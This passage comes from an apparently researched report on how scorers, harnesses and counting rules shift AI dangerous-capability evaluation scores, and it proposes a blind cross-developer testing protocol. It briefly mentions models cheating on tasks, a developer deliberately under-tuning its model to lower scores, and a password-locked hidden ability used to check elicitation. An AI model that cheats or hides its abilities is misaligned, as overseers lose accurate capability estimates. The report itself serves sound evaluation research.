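The scorer stayed the same throughout, but a different one could have changed little, because a flag is either right or wrong. The rule for combining attempts could affect scores more. On InterCode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. Suppose a team counted a task as solved after one success in ten attempts, as the US institute did in its 2024 reports, instead of averaging the attempts. Each of those 45 tasks would gain at least a tenth of its full credit, and Model F's score would rise by at least 5.7 points, which is how much it fell with the worst prompt. If the model solved those tasks in half of its attempts on average, the score would rise by about 28 points.

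Some attempts failed because of faults in the test environment, and even a perfect scorer would have marked them as failures. One prompt told the model to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that failed because the test machine couldn't resolve the web address, and neither model solved the task in any of its ten attempts.

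### Replacing the whole harness

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) made a much bigger change to the input. They tested five open models in five complete harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. The tasks involved calculating clinical scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and using a browser for administrative work. Programs checked most of the results, and the scoring rules were the same for every harness.

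Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for another 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%. The harness mattered most on tasks that required searching long patient histories, where it accounted for 25% of the variance, or 40% with the interaction. On those tasks, the 120B model GPT-OSS answered 36% of the questions correctly in the ZeroClaw harness and 80% in Claude Code. This 44-point gap is far larger than the 9.5-point gap between two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, and close to the largest scoring effect that Li and colleagues measured.

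Wang and colleagues didn't vary the scoring, so these shares don't measure its effect. Neither these shares nor the 94% for judges on MT-Bench can show whether the harness or the scorer matters more.

A second experiment helps explain why a harness can matter so much on long tasks. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness and switched off one feature at a time. Without the feature that summarises older parts of the run when the model's context fills up, the success rate of Qwen 3.6 35B on the browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because in 67 of 72 attempts the record of earlier steps grew too long for the model to continue. Switching off the same feature made no clear difference on the calculation tasks, which are shorter and give a harness fewer chances to help or hinder the model.

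The measured effect of the harness can depend on the scoring rule. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, harnesses differed mainly in how often the model delivered any answer before the run ended. The share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, average scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. A team would therefore report a much larger harness effect if it counted missing answers as failures than if it left them out.

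Counting missing answers as failures is usually right when the question is whether a model can complete a task. But if an answer is missing because the test software crashed, it would be fairer to exclude it and repeat the run.

### Why repeated grading looks so stable

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) found that the models' answers varied more than the grading did. They asked GPT-5.5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 120 expert-level questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts had divided the reference answers into 5,414 claims, and three judges voted on whether each response contained each claim. The researchers collected three sets of answers from every model and had the same panel grade each set three times.

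| Model | Score (%) | Standard deviation between sets of answers (points) | Standard deviation between repeated gradings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Scores varied about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much across new answers as across repeated gradings. These ratios are rough because each model had only three sets of answers. All the deviations are below half a point. This appears to contradict the MT-Bench figures, where changing the judge moved scores by whole points on a ten-point scale.

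The two results are compatible because they concern different changes. Shaik and colleagues ran the same judges again with the same instructions. A panel that is consistently too strict will be about as strict the second time, so repeated grading measures its inconsistency but not its bias. Zhu and colleagues replaced one judge with another, so their scores also reflect the difference in strictness between the two. In metrology terms, repeated grading measures the repeatability of the scoring, and replacing the judge measures part of its reproducibility.

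A further check by Shaik and colleagues suggests that replacing a judge would have mattered in their test too. When they left out one of the three judges, the other two matched the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the claims. If all the changed verdicts went in the same direction, the score would move by 11 to 22 points, but some would probably cancel out, so the real change should be smaller. Gemini was the strictest judge, though, so replacing it with a more lenient one would probably raise scores.

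Sampling new answers to an unchanged prompt measures how random the model is, not how much another team's prompt or harness would change the score. Shaik and colleagues found that longer thinking within the same product tier made no material difference. Moving to the higher tier, GPT-5.5 Pro, raised the best score from about 59% to 63%, but that tier may use a different model as well as a different budget.

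This also explains why the effect of input setup looked so different in the hacking tasks and the medical tasks. The institutes adjusted a shared harness and mostly found small effects, while Wang and colleagues replaced the harness and found large ones. Comparing a replaced judge with an adjusted prompt will tend to make evaluator structure look more important, and comparing a replaced harness with a regraded answer will tend to make input setup look more important. A fair test has to make equally large changes to both, for example by having the same teams exchange whole scorers and whole input setups.

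### Which part matters more on which tasks

Evaluator structure most plausibly moves scores more than input setup when judges grade open-ended answers against a rubric. On MT-Bench and MindEval, where judges graded without an answer key, changing the judge moved averages by one to two points or more on short scales. A biological test in which a model writes advice on a laboratory procedure could have the same weakness. Even for open-ended answers, the claim is only probable, because Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, and prompting differences were the main reason the US and UK institutes' SQuAD2.0 scores differed by 9.4 points in the 2024 pilot.

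When a program can check the answer, as in a capture-the-flag task, graders have little to disagree about. The remaining scoring effects come from rules about cheating, missing answers and repeated attempts. The choice of rule can still double an estimate, as it did for GPT-5.4. But a team can publish the result under every rule with little extra work, whereas measuring an input effect takes new runs.

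Input setup affects scores most on long agentic tasks, where a budget that ends the run too early or a harness that loses track of earlier steps can keep a model from reaching an answer. In a cyber evaluation with many steps and checkable flags, the harness and budget therefore probably affect the score more than the choice between two competent graders. If the model often cheats, the rule for counting cheating could matter just as much.

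None of these six studies crossed several developers' own pipelines for dangerous-capability evaluations. METR's rescoring used a frontier model but changed only the counting rule, and the joint exercise used hacking tasks but changed only the input. Li and colleagues changed both, but used models with 7B to 9B parameters and harmless questions. A developer can't use these studies to tell whether its judge or its harness explains a disagreement with another developer, because the interactions in their results are often as large as the effects of either part alone.

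## A design for comparing developers' pipelines on dangerous capabilities

To find out whether a judge or a harness explains their disagreement, developers would have to test the same models on the same tasks and grade one another's results with their own scorers. The hypothetical protocol below combines methods that researchers have mostly tried one at a time. Its budgets, sizes and threshold are invented.

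Two developers, a government institute and an independent tester each bring a pipeline. They test five models on a capability like the one in the invented cyber task, where the model breaks into a small network to find a flag. Four of the models are commercial. The fifth is an open model with a known ability hidden behind a password, so that the organisers can check how well each team elicits that ability. Three parties are independent of the teams: a coordinator who runs the exercise and publishes the results, a custodian who holds the secret tasks and the key to the codes, and an analyst.

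| Step | Who does it | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the claim and threshold | Teams, developers and coordinator | Practice tasks only |
| Preregister the analysis | Analyst, with comments from the teams | Invented data |
| Run a common baseline | Each team | Model names and practice tasks |
| Elicit within the budget | Each team | Model names, practice tasks and its own practice transcripts |
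| Run the final tasks and freeze the transcripts | Custodian | Everything, but the custodian makes no judgments about scores |
| Grade blind | The teams' scorers and outside experts | Coded transcripts, without model names or other verdicts |
| Analyse and report | Analyst, then coordinator | Coded verdicts first, and names once the analysis is finished |

### Agreeing on the claim and the threshold

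The teams start from the decision the test should inform, which here is whether a developer must add safeguards before release. AISI passes on advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, to work out first which results would change the next step. If the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the score, the test isn't worth running. The teams test the claim that a model can complete at least half of the final tasks, unaided, with no more than 50 million tokens per attempt.

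A threshold of 50% means little by itself, so the coordinator also has human specialists attempt the tasks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much human scores can add. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. On one test, though, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so the comparison was biased in the model's favor. To avoid this, people and models have to attempt the same version of each task.

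The teams must also define success before anyone sees a score. In this design, a flag counts only if the model obtained it by breaking into the permitted machines.

### Preregistering the analysis

The analyst writes a plan, and the coordinator publishes it before the final runs. The plan defines success and specifies how to treat failed runs, which statistical model to use and how to resolve conflicting verdicts. Under the plan, for example, the custodian repeats a run if the test network crashes but counts it as a failure if the model runs out of tokens. The analyst tests the code on invented data, which should expose most mistakes while nobody has a stake in the answer. If a rule proves unworkable, the analyst can change it but must report the result under both versions.

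The main analysis uses a mixed model, which estimates the effects of AI models, input setups, scorers and tasks together. Keller and colleagues demonstrated the method on 22 models and three public benchmarks, and found it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The plan also specifies how to test whether evaluator structure matters more than input setup. The analyst calculates how far a model's score moves, on average, when one team's scorer replaces another's, and does the same for input setups. The analyst also counts how many threshold verdicts each kind of swap reverses. The results will describe only these four pipelines, because even without run-to-run noise, four scorers and four input setups would leave the ratio of scorer variance to input-setup variance uncertain by a factor of about 15 in either direction.

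The plan should also include a commitment to publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI, the government's testing centre, from publishing its assessments of models. A coordinator under a similar restriction could complete the comparison but be unable to release the results, so the teams should keep the right to publish on their own.

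### Baseline, elicitation and frozen transcripts

Before any tuning, all four teams run the same simple harness and prompt on 20 practice tasks, three times per model, for a total of 300 runs per team. A program checks the flags. Because the setups should be identical, a large gap between teams suggests a faulty installation. With a run variance of 1,300, as in the earlier example, chance alone could separate two teams by about 6 points. The baseline would barely detect a fault as large as Singapore's in the 2024 pilot, which lowered its score by 6.3 points, and would miss smaller ones.

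Each team then has 40 hours of staff time per model to find its strongest setup. It logs every change, the reason for it and the effect on the score, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. When the time is up, the team gives the custodian a sealed copy of its setup for each model. The custodian runs these copies on 60 final tasks that no team has seen, with five attempts at each:

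$$4 \text{ setups} \times 5 \text{ models} \times 60 \text{ tasks} \times 5 \text{ attempts} = 6{,}000 \text{ transcripts}$$

The runs cost $60,000 in total at $10 each, which is roughly what the UK AI Security Institute paid on average for cyber runs of up to 50 million tokens. The custodian then freezes the transcripts and the final state of each test machine.

### How many transcripts to grade

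The custodian replaces the names with codes, puts the logs into a common format and runs the teams' scorers on them. If all four scorers grade every transcript, they produce 24,000 gradings. Alternatively, each scorer can grade all 1,500 transcripts from its own team's setup, while the other three scorers grade one randomly chosen attempt out of each five. That takes 6,000 + 3,600 = 9,600 gradings, 60% fewer.

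The precision lost depends on how often the scorers disagree. If two scorers give different verdicts on a share $d$ of $n$ transcripts, and their overall scores differ by $\delta$, the 95% margin on that difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

In the earlier transcript exchange example, the scorers disagreed on 14% of transcripts and their scores differed by 12 points. With those values, the two plans compare as follows.

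| | Every scorer grades everything | One attempt in five exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Total gradings | 24,000 | 9,600 |
| Margin on the difference between two scorers, over all transcripts | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| The same, for one model | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| The same, for one model in one setup | 4.0 points | 9.0 points |

The cheaper plan still measures quite well which scorer is stricter overall, but it is poor at detecting that a scorer is unusually harsh on one model in one harness. The table overstates the loss, because attempts at the same task resemble one another and a fifth attempt adds little information. If the disagreements on attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the full plan's margin in the last row is 6.9 points rather than 4.0. Because the transcripts are frozen, the custodian can have the rest graded later if a close result depends on them.

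More grading can't make up for having only 60 tasks. With the task variance of 1,200 from the earlier example, a model's score in one setup estimates its success on similar tasks with a margin of error of 9.7 points. Doubling the attempts per task would reduce that margin only to 9.2 points, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 6.8. Teams with money to spare would therefore do better to spend it on writing more tasks.

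Experts provide the reference verdicts by labelling 240 of the exchanged transcripts, 12 from each combination of model and setup, without knowing which transcripts anyone else has labelled. The custodian mixes these in with the rest so that no team can treat them differently. If two experts each spend half an hour per transcript, the work takes 240 hours, compared with 6,000 hours for labelling all the transcripts. For a scorer that catches 90% of successes, 120 labelled successes would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points. Any single model would have only about 24 labelled successes, which would widen the margin to 12 points. The experts therefore label 200 more transcripts, still blind, for any combination of model and setup that falls close to the threshold.

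### When pipelines disagree about a threshold

The coordinator should not settle disagreements between pipelines by voting or averaging. A weak pipeline lowers the average without providing evidence that the model lacks the ability, so adding one would make every model look safer.

What to do depends on the cause. If two scorers disagree about the same transcripts, the experts' labels decide, and the analyst corrects both scores. If the corrected scores still differ between input setups, the strongest setup counts, because an attacker would need only one that works. The rule has three outcomes:

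- The model has reached the threshold if its corrected score in any setup is above it by more than the margin of error.
- The model is below the threshold if its corrected scores in all setups are below it by more than the margin, none of them is still rising with the token budget, and the teams recovered most of the hidden ability in the fifth model.
- In every other case the result is unresolved, and the developer applies the extra safeguards until further tests settle it.

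If all four setups were equally good, the highest of their scores would be about 2 points too high on average because of luck, so the analyst widens the margins to allow for choosing from four scores. With 300 attempts in each setup and a program that checks the flags, the widened margin is about 5 points. The corrected scores below are invented percentages, and the threshold is 50%.

| | Setup A | Setup B | Setup C | Setup D | Outcome |
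|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 62 | 55 | 48 | 58 | Reached |
| Model Q | 41 | 38 | 43 | 36 | Below |
| Model R | 52 | 44 | 39 | 47 | Unresolved, so safeguards apply |

Model R does not pass under this rule, because setup A may have revealed an ability that the other teams missed. It would pass by majority vote, since three of the four setups put it below 50%. More attempts with setup A could settle the matter with little extra work.

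The 5-point margin applies to a claim about these 60 tasks. If the claim is about all tasks of this kind, the margin grows to about 12 points, and Model Q becomes unresolved as well. The teams have to choose between the two claims at the start. They also have to accept the rule's underlying value judgment that missing a dangerous ability is worse than delaying a harmless model. That is easier to accept if the safeguards involve extra monitoring than if they require canceling the release.

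### Hazardous material, removed safeguards and refusals

A biological version of the exercise would be harder to run, because the tasks and the model's answers might help someone make a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. For hazardous datasets, it suggests withholding the questions but publishing how the evaluators built and checked them, perhaps with synthetic examples.

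In the design, hazardous transcripts would stay on the custodian's machines, and the teams would send their scorers there. A team whose judge runs only on the developer's own servers would have to use a substitute, so the comparison would measure a different evaluator from the one the team normally uses. The experts would also need security clearance, which would leave fewer people to choose from in an already small group.

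Safeguards cause a second difficulty, since a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. Developers are unlikely to give rivals a version without safeguards, but *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the centre's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A government custodian could host the models without full safeguards and let the teams tune their setups remotely on harmless practice tasks.

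Some refusals will probably remain. Suppose a model completes 30 of 60 tasks, fails 10 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the analyst leaves them out. Its true ability could be from 50% to 83%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have done. The analyst should report that range, and the elicitation isn't finished while the threshold is within it.

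Judges can also refuse to score a response. When Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) compared their two judges with human graders in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to score 12 of the sampled responses. If a judge refuses mainly on the most dangerous answers, most of the missing verdicts will be successes, and dropping them will make the tested model look less capable. The preregistered plan should have an expert grade those responses.

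Keeping the tasks secret requires an organisation that can run models on data their developers never see. NIST, the US standards agency, started a programme to do this in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a closed environment in which NIST tests models on blind datasets with common metrics. The programme's first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet test dangerous capabilities. DualChem comes closer to doing so, with 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI built it with the US centre, since renamed CAISSI, and keeps the data private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has run about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered most questions even when they identified the possible misuse, which suggests that refusals may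 matter less on ambiguous questions than on openly harmful ones.

### What existing standards and proposals cover

Most existing standards concern how developers report their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the sections of model reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers would report an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and how well the graders agreed. They would also state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. They could give sensitive details to an independent third party, which would then confirm in the report that it had seen them.

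Reed and two colleagues, who all helped to create the checklist, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports gave an example question, described elicitation in full or stated what result would refute its conclusions. All three came out in spring 2025, before the checklist, so they show what developers disclosed without being prompted by it, and later reports may be better.

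STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Four teams could each meet every criterion and still publish scores that nobody can compare, though a reader could see how the tests differed. The design needs that information, so its coordinator could use the checklist as the template for the final report.

Official guidance on running the tests is more extensive, but it is unfinished. In January 2026, NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, and the agency had apparently not issued a final version by early December. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. For instance, they don't measure uplift,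 which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft on that subject for comment in November. The constructed design doesn't measure uplift either, because it tests models working alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that some of its members' outside assessors repeat a developer's tests to confirm the results, often where a score is surprising or close to a threshold, while others test the model with their own methods. The constructed design combines both approaches, because each team uses its own pipeline and has its transcripts graded by the other teams. The Forum says that repeating a test often reveals errors in the original code or bias in the scoring. It also acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to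 compare.

A more ambitious proposal is to have outside organisations run all the tests that developers publish at a model's launch, much as Euro NCAP crash-tests cars. One good reason to consider this is that developers' methods differ. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. If a model solved 350 of the 500, leaving out 23 tasks could change its score to anywhere from 68.6% to 73.4%, depending on which tasks were left out. Under the proposal, a developer would submit its model at least a week before release. The tester would run it in a standard setup and, if the developer wished, in the developer's own harness, and publish both scores. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and sign a joint report.

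Euro NCAP's history suggests a voluntary scheme can work. When it began in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn the top rating, and five months later a Volvo did. But carmakers want a high safety rating because it sells cars. A developer gains nothing commercially from a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so pressure from buyers would do less to persuade developers to take part, and governments or large customers would probably have to require it. A single outside tester also has only one pipeline, so if its judge were too strict, every model's score would be wrong in the same direction. The exchange between four teams is meant to expose this kind of error.

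Emmerson and colleagues have gone furthest in building a pipeline that outsiders can inspect. Their open pipeline takes 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorts them into the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and runs 18 models on them. They reworded each item in four ways and embedded it in a simulated work setting. They scored each model on its average result over these versions and on its worst result for each item. Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores.

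Part of that fall could be chance. A model that gives a safe answer 90% of the time, regardless of the wording, will be safe in all five versions of an item only 59% of the time. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers would have to compare these results with five repeats of the same wording. Some rewordings also changed the question. A blind reviewer judged that 83% of a sample preserved the original harm.

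The judges in this pipeline agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, so the grading looks sound. But this is again one pipeline applied to many models, and it mainly measures whether a model behaves safely rather than the most it can do. Capability enters the overall score through a general index, which readers can weight as they like. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability index of 60 gets an overall score of 80 if capability has no weight, 57 if the two have equal weight and 40 if only capability counts. Letting readers choose the weight is useful, but a team applying a threshold must fix it beforehand.

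### Objections

Standardising can spread one mistake to every team. OpenAI's report on o3 included a virology test that asked the model to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later asked both models to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The questions had also changed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole difference. If four teams had agreed on the easier format, all four would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The design reduces this risk by standardising the claim, the tasks and the reporting while leaving the harness and scorer to each team. The shared tasks still carry the risk, so the teams should keep running their own tests outside the comparison.

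NIST takes a similar view in another draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This method suits a hospital choosing software better than a regulator applying one threshold to several developers, because the developers need at least one test in common.

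Developers might also learn to game a fixed test, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage this. Secret tasks make it harder to train for the test, especially if the custodian replaces most of them each round and keeps a few to link scores between rounds. A developer could also try to lower its own model's score by tuning it half-heartedly, but this would achieve little because three other teams tune the same model and the highest valid score counts.

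The worry about trade secrets is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that exact replication may be impossible if it would expose company-sensitive techniques or infrastructure. Sealed setups keep a developer's code from its rivals, and the custodian can remove system prompts from the copies that graders receive. But the transcripts still contain the model's commands and the harness's responses, and an expert could infer a good deal from these about how the harness works. Developers would have to trust the custodian with the full transcripts, and some may refuse to let rivals' staff read even the edited ones. Only the rivals' software and the outside experts would then see the edited transcripts, which would make odd verdicts harder to investigate.

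Speed matters because developers release models every few weeks. Most of the work goes into the tasks, the plan and the scorers, which the teams can prepare once and use for several models. Adding one model would take 1,200 runs costing about $12,000, 1,920 gradings, 160 hours of elicitation across the four teams and 48 hours of expert labelling. Finishing this in two or three weeks seems feasible if the staff are available, but the crash-test proposal allows only one week. A late result is still useful for a model that people can use only through its developer's servers, since the developer can add safeguards after release. Developers usually can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, so an open-weight release would have to wait for the result.
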